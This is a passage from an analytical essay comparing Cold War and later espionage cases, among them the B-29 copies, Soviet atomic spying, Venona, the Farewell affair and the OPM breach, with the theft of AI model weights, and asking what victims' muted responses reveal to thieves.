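By mid-1944 the refusal had become conditional. Harriman (1944), the American ambassador in Moscow, told President Roosevelt in *Stalin and Harriman discuss Far East Air Power* that he had offered Stalin heavy bombers on 10 June. The United States would start deliveries that autumn and would train Soviet crews, once the two countries had agreed on American use of air bases in the Soviet Far East. Harriman did not name the type of bomber. The Americans never got the bases for their bombers. Stalin could learn from the offer how much they wanted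 the bases, but it was poor evidence of goodwill because they were asking for something in return.

On 29 July 1944, a B-29 named Ramp Tramp had electrical trouble after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria and landed at Vladivostok. Two more B-29s landed there later that year, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union was neutral in the war against Japan, and under international law a neutral country was expected to hold any warplane that came down on its territory. Stalin also had good reason not to provoke Japan while he was fighting Germany. His secret police eventually smuggled the crews into Iran in staged escapes, but he kept the aircraft, even after he joined the war against Japan in August 1945 and neutrality was no longer a reason to hold them.

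Washington pressed hard for the return of its airmen, but much less for its bombers. According to Smithsonian magazine, Washington quietly accepted the loss of the bombers to stay on good terms with Moscow, and it asked the returning crews to keep silent. HistoryNet describes a similar order to an earlier crew, which had landed near Vladivostok after bombing Tokyo in 1942. Publicity could have closed the escape route to other airmen. Stalin could therefore explain the American silence in several ways without assuming that Washington was happy for him to have the B-29.

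When the Americans tolerated the Soviet Union keeping their B-29s, they also didn't know it would copy them. Stalin ordered the copying only on 22 June 1945, almost a year after Ramp Tramp landed. He told Andrei Tupolev, a designer he had once imprisoned, to produce an exact copy within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and went on flying the third. They analysed about 105,000 parts, made 40,000 detailed drawings and drew on more than 900 factories and institutes. Soviet plants couldn't roll aluminium to the American sixteenth of an inch, so Tupolev varied the thickness of the skin. They also couldn't make the large tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

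Vasiliy Reshetnikov, a Soviet bomber pilot, later called the arrival of the B-29s a "gift from God", a phrase that does not credit the American government. The Soviet engineers were puzzled by a plaque beside the bombardier's seat. According to the plaque, workers at Boeing's factory in Wichita had asked for the aircraft to be named after General H. H. Arnold, the head of the American air force. The engineers marvelled that workers would honour a general, because Soviet propaganda had taught them to expect class struggle. The plaque may have taught them something about American society, but it did not show what the American government would do with its bombers. The aircraft's design showed that the Americans meant to bomb distant targets, which they were already doing in Japan.

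Western observers first saw the copy, the Tu-4, at a Moscow air show in August 1947. Three bombers flew past, and the observers assumed they were the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version of the same design. By 1950 the Soviet Union had more than 270 Tu-4s in service, and in October 1951 one dropped an atomic bomb in a test.

The United States responded with anti-aircraft missiles and radar-guided guns, although a Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. The United States would also have needed such defences against a bomber the Soviets had designed themselves. Neither magazine describes any American punishment for the copying. The case therefore shows the United States reacting to a new Soviet capability, but it offers little evidence that the copying made the United States think worse of the Soviet Union.

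### What the atomic spies passed on

Soviet spies began collecting atomic secrets before the United States had seriously started work on a bomb. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. By October their report had reached Moscow through John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says Moscow did nothing with the report because the German army was approaching the capital and because Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, found the information too good and suspected a trap.

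Beria was wrong about the British, who had not chosen to give him anything. His mistake shows that a thief who is already suspicious enough can take a successful theft as evidence of the victim's hostile intent. He also distrusted his own scientists. When one of them showed him a piece of plutonium and said it was warm, Beria objected that the man could have heated it.

The most valuable information came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed secrets to Moscow. David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, supplied sketches. Fuchs explained a property of plutonium that ruled out the simplest kind of bomb. Soviet physicists couldn't yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Fuchs also described the design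 that the Americans later used on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it.

The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) shows some of what the spies supplied. It told Beria that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July; the test took place on 16 July. It described a 5-kilogram plutonium sphere inside 11 centimetres of aluminium and 46 centimetres of explosive, and predicted a blast equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT, about a quarter to a third of the true figure. It also listed American stocks of plutonium and uranium-235.

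The letter did not discuss how the Americans would use the bomb, and Holloway has seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan to drop it on Japan. Soviet intelligence could describe the inside of the weapon quite accurately, but it apparently did not learn of the American decision that would matter most to Stalin.

Spies did supply some evidence about American aims by reporting what the Americans were doing with uranium, rather than how their bomb worked. Moscow learned that American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to come under Soviet occupation, and that American aircraft had bombed a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence correctly understood that the Americans wanted to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. Spying on a rival's decisions can reveal its intentions in a way that merely copying its technology can't.

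### What Stalin concluded at Potsdam and after Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project by mid-1945 but felt no urgency to catch up, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. In May, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

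On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman walked over to Stalin and casually mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, later recalled that the conversation lasted no more than a minute. In 1958 he said that he had hoped to keep the Soviet Union out of the war with Japan, and feared that Stalin would join it sooner if he understood the bomb's potential. Byrnes gave a similar account years later in a television programme, which NZPA-Reuter's *War-time Ally Mistrusted* covered.

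Stalin already knew about the American project, and had probably seen the information in the July letter before he left for Potsdam. Witnesses disagree about his reply to Truman. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan, the British Foreign Secretary heard only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered a silent nod. Three Soviet officials at the conference later wrote that Stalin had privately talked of speeding up the Soviet project, because the Americans would otherwise use the bomb to shape the peace.

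If these memoirs are accurate, Stalin judged American aims by how little Truman had told him. He could do so only because his spies had already told him what Truman was leaving out. Espionage can therefore affect how a rival sees the victim state by exposing that state's secrecy, even if the stolen designs reveal nothing about its intentions. But the three men wrote long after the event, and Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan and made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima.

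The Americans destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Holloway argues in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and his colleagues thought the bombing unnecessary, since Japan was already close to defeat, and believed it was directed against them, to deprive them of gains in the Far East and intimidate them in Europe. Stalin brought forward his attack on Japan by two days, and on 20 August he set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* argues that the bombing also pushed Moscow to intensify its spying.

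Stalin may have been partly right about American motives. Byrnes did see the bomb as a source of political pressure on Moscow, but historians still dispute how much this mattered to Truman, according to an introduction to the subject by the National Security Archive. Stalin could have overestimated how much the bombing of Hiroshima revealed, since a United States that wanted only to end the war quickly might also have done it, but he was at least judging the Americans by their own decision.

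Two days after the bombing, Stalin discussed the new weapon with Harriman. According to the American record, reproduced in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* (2022), he said that Soviet scientists had tried to make such a bomb and failed, and that England had got nowhere with its research, though Moscow had had the British report since 1941. He also agreed that the bomb could mean the end of aggressors if the secret was well kept. Harriman could not have guessed from this conversation that Soviet agents already had the design.

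The Soviet hydrogen bomb program followed a similar course. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an account of American ideas for the weapon. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study it, and in the summer of 1949 their physicists recommended going ahead. Beria, who was preoccupied with the first Soviet atomic test, did nothing. At the end of January 1950 Truman announced publicly that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and within a month Stalin had signed the orders to build one.

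In both cases Soviet leaders reacted much more strongly to public American actions than to spies' reports. They may just have become surer that the weapon was worth building. Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked, and Truman's announcement showed that American scientists took the hydrogen bomb seriously. Faster work on a Soviet bomb is therefore weak evidence that Stalin had changed his mind about American intentions.

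Stalin's diplomacy is better evidence of how he read American intentions. Holloway thinks that Hiroshima made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he expected the Americans to treat any concession as proof that their pressure was working. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He did not expect an American attack soon, and spoke of another great war in perhaps twenty or thirty years. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, argues that he wanted the bomb more as a mark of great-power status than for its military use. He seems to have concluded that the Americans would try to use their lead to extract concessions rather than to attack.

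### Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow

In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned on 11 September that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust and drive Moscow into a secret and rather desperate arms race. He thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether it was a willing partner by then.

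Stimson wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly, with British support, before taking the matter to other countries. He suggested that it might offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if the British and the Russians did the same. It could also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. A further agreement might cover sharing the civilian benefits of atomic energy. He accepted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and that it might help Moscow build a bomb a little sooner.

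Stimson argued for taking the risk on the grounds that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Kydd argues more modestly, in his theory of reassurance, that taking a risk can show a rival what the risk-taker is like. Stimson hoped to change the Soviet Union as well as inform it. In July, he had advised Truman to go slowly on sharing the bomb until the Soviet Union became freer. By September, he thought that demanding such changes would only cause resentment, and that they were more likely to follow from cooperation than to precede it.

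On 21 September, Truman's cabinet discussed Stimson's plan, the core of which was a direct approach to Moscow. According to a history of the bomb by OSTI, the American energy department's office for scientific information, the discussion centred instead on sharing atomic information. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and wanted public approval before the government gave it away. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of polled members of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson supported Stimson and pointed out that his plan did not involve revealing how to make the weapon. Truman told Stimson he agreed with the approach but never fully committed himself to it.

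The cabinet didn't know that Moscow already had a detailed description of the bomb. A government that wanted to dominate the Soviet Union would have been reluctant to share a design it believed was still secret. Stalin could therefore have learned something about American intentions from an offer to share it, even though he would have gained few new facts about the bomb. He would have learned less from the same offer if the Americans had known about the theft.

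Stimson's suggestion to stop production and lock away the bombs might have revealed even more about American intentions, since spies couldn't give Stalin a stockpile. But Stalin would have needed a way to check that the Americans were keeping their word, and the memorandum doesn't provide one.

Holloway doubts that any approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb. He began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who hoped that openness could make the bomb a basis for international cooperation, but he came to think this very unlikely. He still believes Truman should have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam that the Americans had the bomb and meant to use it. He thinks that telling Stalin even what he already knew might have reduced the damage to relations, but concedes that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

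According to Holloway, the two governments had no substantive exchange about the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of United Nations negotiations in June 1946. In December 1945 they did arrange talks on atomic energy in Moscow (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*, 1945).

Moscow could meanwhile learn about American attitudes from newspapers, without using spies. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *TASS Digest, 'The Mexican Press about Byrnes' Statement; etc.'* (1945), a summary of foreign news by the Soviet news agency, covers the American refusal to share technical information. It also reports a warning by the American chemist Irving Langmuir that a Soviet Union with the bomb might destroy the United States if American research stood still. The agency thought such statements were slanders.

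### Secrecy, spy trials and the break with Britain

The United States kept its atomic work secret long before it knew how much the Soviet Union had stolen. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the project and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They also agreed that their countries would continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

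The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the American programme under a civilian commission and barred it from sharing most atomic information with other countries. Anyone who passed on secrets with intent to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

Espionage was one reason for these rules. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of a spy ring. The story became public in February 1946, while Congress was working on the bill, and a month later British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had given Soviet agents samples of uranium. The scandal helped members who wanted stricter secrecy. But most members of Congress had opposed sharing before they heard of any of this, and nobody in Washington yet knew about Fuchs or Hall. Congress would probably have tried to protect the American monopoly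 even without the scandal, though perhaps with milder rules.

The Act hurt Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and expected the wartime partnership to continue. Few members of Congress knew about the agreements with Britain when they voted, so their decision was hardly a judgement on British security. The British government decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb. The two countries resumed a limited exchange of information in 1948, and by the end of 1949 they were discussing a much closer partnership.

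In January 1950 Fuchs, by then a senior scientist at Britain's atomic research establishment, confessed to spying for Moscow. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The scandal helped end talks on closer partnership with Washington, which did not restore full cooperation until 1958. His confession also led investigators to his American courier, and through him to Greenglass and to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Investigators arrested the Rosenbergs that summer, and the government executed them in 1953. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because the main evidence came from the secret Venona decrypts.

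It is harder to show that the theft itself worsened relations between Washington and Moscow, because they had already collapsed by the time the Americans learned of it. By then the Soviet Union had taken control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States and its allies had founded NATO. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that it was impossible to determine how far the Soviet project had got. On 9 September 1949 he received the first report of radioactive traces from a Soviet test (Burr, 2019). American distrust before then owed little to Fuchs, whose spying went undetected for nearly all of that time.

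The successful Soviet test alarmed Washington and led directly to the debate about the hydrogen bomb. Espionage helped the Soviet Union test sooner, though Holloway thinks its physicists could have built the bomb without it, but more slowly. The United States responded to the narrower gap by trying to move ahead again.

The American countermeasures also cannot explain why Stalin first became suspicious. He had made the bomb his highest priority a year before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, and had decided to resist American pressure well before the spy trials. The countermeasures may have confirmed his suspicion, but there is no good evidence of how much. These events are compatible with the theory that a theft leads to countermeasures, which the thief then mistakes for hostility, but they give it little direct support.

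### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Both cases fit the claim that a theft reveals nothing about its victim's intentions. Soviet engineers learned how to make a bomber and Soviet physicists a bomb, while Stalin judged American aims mainly by what the Americans did and what they kept from him. But historians can't know whether he would have thought differently without the spies. He also believed, as a Leninist, that capitalist powers would sooner or later cause another war, so even a generous American offer might not have changed his mind much. Because he already held his opinion so firmly, the fact that he kept it after a theft is weak evidence that thefts reveal nothing about intentions.

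Copying was also much slower in the 1940s. Tupolev needed two years and much of Soviet industry to reproduce a bomber, even with the original to examine. Fuchs had described the atomic bomb by the middle of 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949, and by 1951 its atomic programme involved more than 600,000 people. A state that steals model weights can copy the file at once and run the model within days if it has suitable chips. Stimson believed he had at least four years to build trust before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but a model's owner might have no such interval after a theft.

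Copying a file also leaves the owner's copy in place. The US government knew that its bombers were missing, even if it did not foresee what would happen to them, so its silence was a decision. Nothing was missing from Los Alamos when Fuchs passed on its secrets, and the Americans took years to identify him. Weight theft is similar to the atomic case in this way, so a thief usually has less reason to interpret the victim's silence as a choice. But the thief obtains a finished product, as the Soviets did with the B-29.

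The American government also owned its atomic bombs and decided where to use them, so Stalin had good reason to treat Hiroshima as evidence of its policy. A rival that stole a company's AI model would first have to work out which decisions about the model the government had any part in.

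## Victims who knew of a theft and said little

Washington said little about the loss of the bombers at Vladivostok, and American officials also chose a muted response to three other thefts they discovered. They did so for different reasons, and the thief did not always know that it had been caught.

### Venona

In February 1943 the US Army assigned Gene Grabeel to work on thousands of coded telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) says the officer who ordered the work seemed particularly worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler.

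A Soviet clerk used a codebook to turn a message into groups of digits, then added random digits from a pad. Each page of the pad was meant to be used only once, which should have made the result unbreakable. But for a few months in early 1942, with the Soviet Union under great strain, Soviet intelligence printed more than 35,000 of these pages in duplicate. When two messages used the same page, analysts could cancel out the random digits and attack the code underneath.

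In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old message that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The army cautiously told the FBI about the decryption work in the late summer of 1947, according to *Venona Story* (2019), a history by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) describes how, by 1948, the cables showed that Moscow had recruited spies in almost every major American agency of military or diplomatic importance.

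Washington publicly exposed some of these spies but hid how it had found them. In March 1949 FBI agents arrested Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, after a lead from the cables. The FBI's director, or possibly someone above him, forbade using the cables as evidence at her trial, so an agent testified that the suspicion had come from a "confidential informant". Coplon's convictions did not survive appeal. The same secrecy probably helped Theodore Hall, one of the atomic spies, avoid prosecution.

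Moscow knew much more about Venona than the American public did. In 1945, William Weisband, whom the FBI later identified as a Soviet agent, joined the unit that worked on the cables. By 1947 he could have reported that the Americans were reading KGB messages. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, regularly received the translations after his posting to Washington in autumn 1949.

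The KGB was too late to protect its messages, having already sent nearly all of those the Americans could break, but it could still protect some of its people. By several accounts, in October 1949 it began telling American agents who had dealt with Klaus Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Philby's warnings enabled the British diplomat Donald Maclean and the American courier Morris Cohen to escape.

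Benson and Warner call this a double dilemma, because each side now had a source too valuable to risk. The FBI had to be careful about which suspects it pursued, and the KGB about which agents it rescued. Moscow therefore had a good explanation for Hall's freedom other than American goodwill. At least until it began to suspect Weisband in 1950, Washington could not have meant its silence to reassure Moscow, because it had no idea that Moscow knew the secret it was keeping.

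American officials kept the secret long after Moscow had learned it. The NSA ended the programme in 1980 but didn't release the first translations until July 1995. Benson and Warner find the secrecy understandable in the early 1950s, when war with the Soviet Union seemed possible and commanders wouldn't have wanted to give up any advantage in codebreaking, even one Moscow already knew about. But officials can stay silent after their original reason no longer applies, which makes their silence even harder for a thief to interpret.

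The secrecy also misled Americans. Some suspected that the government was leaving known spies at large, while others thought it was scapegoating people such as Julius Rosenberg. President Truman insisted that wartime espionage had been insignificant. Benson and Warner think he either never heard about the cables or didn't grasp their importance. His remarks could have led a foreign observer to mistake his ignorance for tolerance of Soviet spying, even though other parts of his government knew about the thefts in detail.

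The few who did know grew more suspicious. The cables had proved that Soviet intelligence was capable and aggressive, and that some of its wartime agents remained unidentified. Senior CIA and FBI officers decided to investigate every tip from a defector, and some at the CIA came to fear that Moscow was staging defections to mislead them. American counterintelligence spent much of the 1960s trying to rule this out. Benson and Warner report that the possibility now looks remote. In this case the theft did make the victim think worse of the thief, and that effect lasted much longer than the stolen secrets stayed useful.

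### The Farewell affair

For most of the 1970s, the US government said little about Soviet theft of Western technology because few officials believed there was an organised campaign, so a Soviet officer would have been wrong to take the lack of protest as consent. The KGB set up a department to steal this technology in 1970, with an operating arm called Line X. In *Duping the Soviets*, Gus Weiss recalls that he and a few colleagues in government suspected a master plan, but the officials in charge of intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence. Line X meanwhile obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it was ordered to collect.

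American officials did once let the thieves know that they had noticed. The Department of Commerce discovered that Line X was trying to buy an embargoed computer through a dummy company. Officials intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags and a note that Weiss considered too rude to quote.

In July 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, told President Reagan about a French source inside the KGB. The source was Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French called Farewell. He had supplied 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers and showed what technology the Soviet Union still wanted.

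The United States now knew what the Soviets had taken and what they would try to take next. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply the goods on the list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. He believed the plan would work even if a double agent betrayed it, because the Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected. Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

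According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans were used in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. The US government kept quiet so that Line X would go on collecting. In the theory of silence, this makes the United States an intolerant owner that hid its anger because an unsuspecting thief is easier to hurt.

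How much damage the altered goods did is uncertain. Weiss had proposed the operation and was proud of it, and he gives few places or dates. He also describes Soviet quality control as poor, so some of these factories would have had breakdowns anyway. Later retellings may not be independent of his account. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), for example, cites Weiss on the KGB's collection effort.

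The most famous claim, that CIA computer sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia, is also the most doubtful. It appears in a 2004 Taipei Times column by a man who had worked near Weiss in the Nixon administration. Weiss mentions the pipeline turbines but no explosion. A retired KGB officer from the region denied in 2004 that sabotage had caused one, though he would have had his own reasons to deny it.

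The silence ended when Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn allied governments about Line X. The warnings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Vetrov, meanwhile, had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying. After that, the KGB had good reason to suspect that the West had its shopping list. Weiss nevertheless claims that the KGB never detected the altered products. If he is right, the general distrust he had predicted may never have set in. Only Soviet records could settle this, and his account cites none on this point.

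### The stolen personnel files and the understanding of 2015

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had copied many of its files on federal employees. The intruders took data on about 22 million people, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. A foreign intelligence service could use these to identify American officials and look for their weaknesses.

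James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in the theft. He also said that you had to salute the Chinese for what they had done, and that American intelligence wouldn't have hesitated to do the same. The Obama administration never formally accused China.

U.S. officials had reasons for this restraint beyond the idea that governments may spy on other governments. The Washington Post reported that summer that officials were reluctant to reveal the evidence their investigators had gathered. The New York Times reported that President Obama had decided to retaliate but that his advisers were still debating how. By these accounts, even a victim that openly admired the theft was also protecting its sources and considering a reprisal.

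The Obama administration took a much harder line on spying for commercial gain. In May 2014 it had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it let the press know it was preparing sanctions against Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he and Obama announced an understanding that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The understanding did not cover spying for national security, so it would not have ruled out the theft of the personnel files.

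Some evidence suggests that China changed its behaviour. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. Another security company, CrowdStrike, saw attempts to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies within weeks of the announcement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating its promise, and that December they charged two men with hacking on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security.

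American pressure may explain the fall, since the indictments came shortly before it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it harder for military hackers to steal secrets for private clients. The thefts may also have become less visible as the work passed from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security. FireEye gave weight to both American pressure and Xi's reforms. All three explanations could be true, and the counts of detected intrusions can't show how much each contributed.

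None of this suggests that American leniency over the personnel files made Beijing more cooperative. If American policy had any effect, it was probably through the indictments and the threat of sanctions. Beijing could also have learned from the contrast which kinds of theft Washington would punish, but not how the United States would use a position of dominance. Stolen model weights would blur the line between commercial theft and spying for national security, since they are a company's trade secret and also useful to an army. A government that took them could say it had done so for its own security.

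### Why the United States tolerates cyberattacks

In *Restraint under conditions of uncertainty*, Kaminska (2021) asks why the United States so often fails to punish attacks after promising to do so. She defines a meaningful punishment as one that is swift, costly and transparent. She argues that the United States fails to follow through because it is a "risk society", a term from the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens for a society preoccupied with the hazards that its own technology creates.

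In her account, two features of computer networks make such a society hesitate. They are so interconnected that nobody can reliably predict how far an attack or a reprisal will spread. Attackers can also copy one another's tools, which makes it harder to identify them and gives destructive weapons to weaker states and criminals. Officials therefore fear blaming the wrong state, damaging bystanders or starting an escalation that would hurt America more than its opponent. They respond with weak sanctions and indictments, or not at all, and concentrate on preventing the next attack and limiting the damage.

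Kaminska supports this with a study of a single country under Presidents Obama and Trump. She uses official documents, memoirs and press investigations, and checks what officials said in public against her own interviews. Three attacks supply most of the evidence:

- Between late 2011 and May 2013, Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic. Clapper recalled that the first instinct was to hit back. Officials considered breaking into servers in Iran to stop the attacks, but feared a bigger attack on the banks. They asked 120 countries to help disrupt the hijacked computers involved.
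- In 2016 Russia interfered in the American presidential election. The administration considered sanctions that could have devastated the Russian economy, but worried that Moscow would respond by tampering with the vote count. It imposed light sanctions in December. One senior official later said, "I feel like we sort of choked".
- In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused damage estimated at $10 billion. Washington blamed Russia in February 2018. The sanctions that followed in March covered several other Russian actions as well, so it was hard to tell what punishment was for NotPetya.

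The first two cases are good evidence that fear of escalation restrained American officials, because participants in the discussions said so. They are weaker evidence that this fear is particular to the United States. Kaminska acknowledges that generalising from one country is difficult, and she describes similar restraint in Britain after the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted its health service. She contrasts the United States with Iran, which has retaliated readily, but doesn't study Iranian decisions in the same depth.

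She also considers whether the United States retaliated in secret. She thinks a significant retaliatory cyberattack would probably have become public, because malicious software tends to spread and security companies look for it. This seems reasonable for software, but if Weiss is right, the Farewell operation shows that a victim can also retaliate through faulty goods without the thief ever noticing. After 2018, American policy also moved towards disrupting attackers inside their own networks, mostly covertly. In one such operation, American operatives took down a Russian company's servers to stop it from interfering in the 2018 congressional elections, and the public learned of this only months later.

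Other researchers disagree about whether restraint depends on the country. *Risk and uncertainty can be analyzed in cyberspace* (2021) argues that states perceive risk online very differently and often incompatibly, which fits Kaminska's account. The Cato Institute's *How Cyber Restraint Makes Us All Safer* argues instead that all states are restrained online because every part of a modern society is vulnerable to attack, citing Russia's restraint during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If so, a muted response would reveal even less about the victim, since nearly any state would have given one.

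Part of Kaminska's argument is that the American public itself dislikes risk. She cites survey research by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in which Americans favoured restraint after cyberattacks, partly for fear of escalation. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, reviews earlier experiments with more varied results. People favoured restraint after election interference but supported retaliation after a cyberattack that killed someone. The public's caution therefore seems to depend on the harm done, so a theft that kills nobody may produce little pressure to respond.

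Kaminska leaves out operations that only gather information, including most of China's, because the United States has not promised to punish them in the same way. Her study therefore doesn't explain the response to the theft of the personnel files, although one measure she describes, a 30-day drive to tighten security on government networks, began the month the theft became public. Copying model weights would also fall outside her study. An owner might also hold back after such a theft because it fears escalation, but it might equally do so because it regards spying as normal.

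That second reason was available to the United States after the SolarWinds campaign, discovered in 2020, in which Russian hackers entered American government networks through a software supplier. In a later commentary, Kaminska wrote that it seemed to be the kind of espionage that the United States and its closest allies doubtless carry out themselves. The White House quickly rejected a press report that it was preparing a "cyberstrike" in reply. War on the Rocks' *Why Restraint in the Real World Encourages Digital Espionage* goes further and argues that intelligence work can relieve tension in a crisis and reduce the need for military action. A government that believes this has a reason to tolerate some spying by its rivals, however it otherwise intends to treat them.

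### What the thieves concluded

The table compares the cases. The last column is thin because nearly all the evidence comes from the victim's side.

| Case | Main reasons for the muted response | Did the thief know it had been detected? | Recorded reaction of the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venona | Protecting the codebreaking | Yes, through its own agents | Warned some of its spies |
| Farewell | Hiding retaliation | Probably not at first | None to the altered goods |
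| Personnel files | Espionage seen as normal; protecting sources | Yes, from public statements | Denied responsibility |
| Attacks studied by Kaminska | Fear of escalation; doubts about attribution | Yes, at least once Washington had blamed it | Further attacks, according to American officials |

There is no record of a thief in these cases mistaking silence for goodwill. American officials have often said that attackers take it for weakness. Admiral Michael Rogers told senators in 2014 that America's slow procedures led adversaries to believe, "rightly or wrongly", that it lacked the will to respond. In 2018, as head of the NSA, he said that the consequences Vladimir Putin had faced for interfering in the election had been too light to change his behaviour. A commission set up by Congress warned that failing to punish attackers signalled that their conduct was acceptable.

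These are American guesses about what foreigners think, from people who were mostly arguing for a stronger response. The attacks did continue, but an attacker may go on because it gains more than it loses, whatever it believes about the victim's resolve. An attacker can also be undeterred without being reassured about the victim's intentions. In a leaked document, the NSA interpreted Iran's attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western operations against Iran's nuclear programme, so the NSA at least didn't think that Iran had come to see the United States as benign.

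Suspicions of a trap are better documented, though a victim's silence did not cause them. Beria doubted the British atomic report. In 1985 Mitterrand came to suspect that Vetrov had been a CIA plant all along, sent to test whether France would share what it learned. According to Weiss, Mitterrand was wrong, and he dismissed the head of the French service because of this suspicion. He suspected the Americans even though France was their ally and had received the documents from a volunteer.

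The missing evidence may exist in archives that outsiders can't freely use. Historians have seen parts of some KGB files, and the account of Philby's warnings draws on one researcher's notes from the file on Guy Burgess, who fled with Maclean. Such notes can show when Moscow learned that its agents were in danger without revealing what its leaders thought of American restraint. China has published no internal assessment of the American response to the theft of the personnel files. In December 2015 its state news agency described the breach as a crime and not the work of a government, which Beijing would have had reason to say in any case. Records of the Russian and Iranian deliberations about the attacks Kaminska studied are also closed.

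The closest thing to a test of goodwill comes from the Second World War, before Venona had produced anything. In May 1941 the FBI arrested Gaik Ovakimian, the KGB's chief in New York. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the following month, and in July the US government let Ovakimian go home. His successor reached America on 25 December. In 1942 Roosevelt commuted the prison sentence of Earl Browder, the leader of the American Communist Party, for the sake of relations with Moscow. When American intelligence officers bought Soviet code documents from Finnish codebreakers in late 1944, the Secretary of State insisted on giving them back, and the White House ordered them returned to the Soviet embassy.

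In these cases the United States held back because it wanted good relations, and Moscow could see this. Soviet spying continued throughout. Benson and Warner write that Moscow at first wanted American secrets mainly to use against Germany, and that by the end of the war it saw the United States as a rival and even a threat. Moscow may have valued the American gestures and spied anyway. But Washington needed the Soviet army to defeat Hitler, so Moscow could explain American leniency without assuming it would last.

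## American responses to the taking of AI capabilities, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have conducted much of their dispute over AI in public, so outsiders can see some of what each side said about the other's behaviour. But most of the dispute concerns distillation rather than stolen weights, so it is better evidence of how an owner responds to a loss than of what a thief would conclude from the theft.

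### The distillation campaigns

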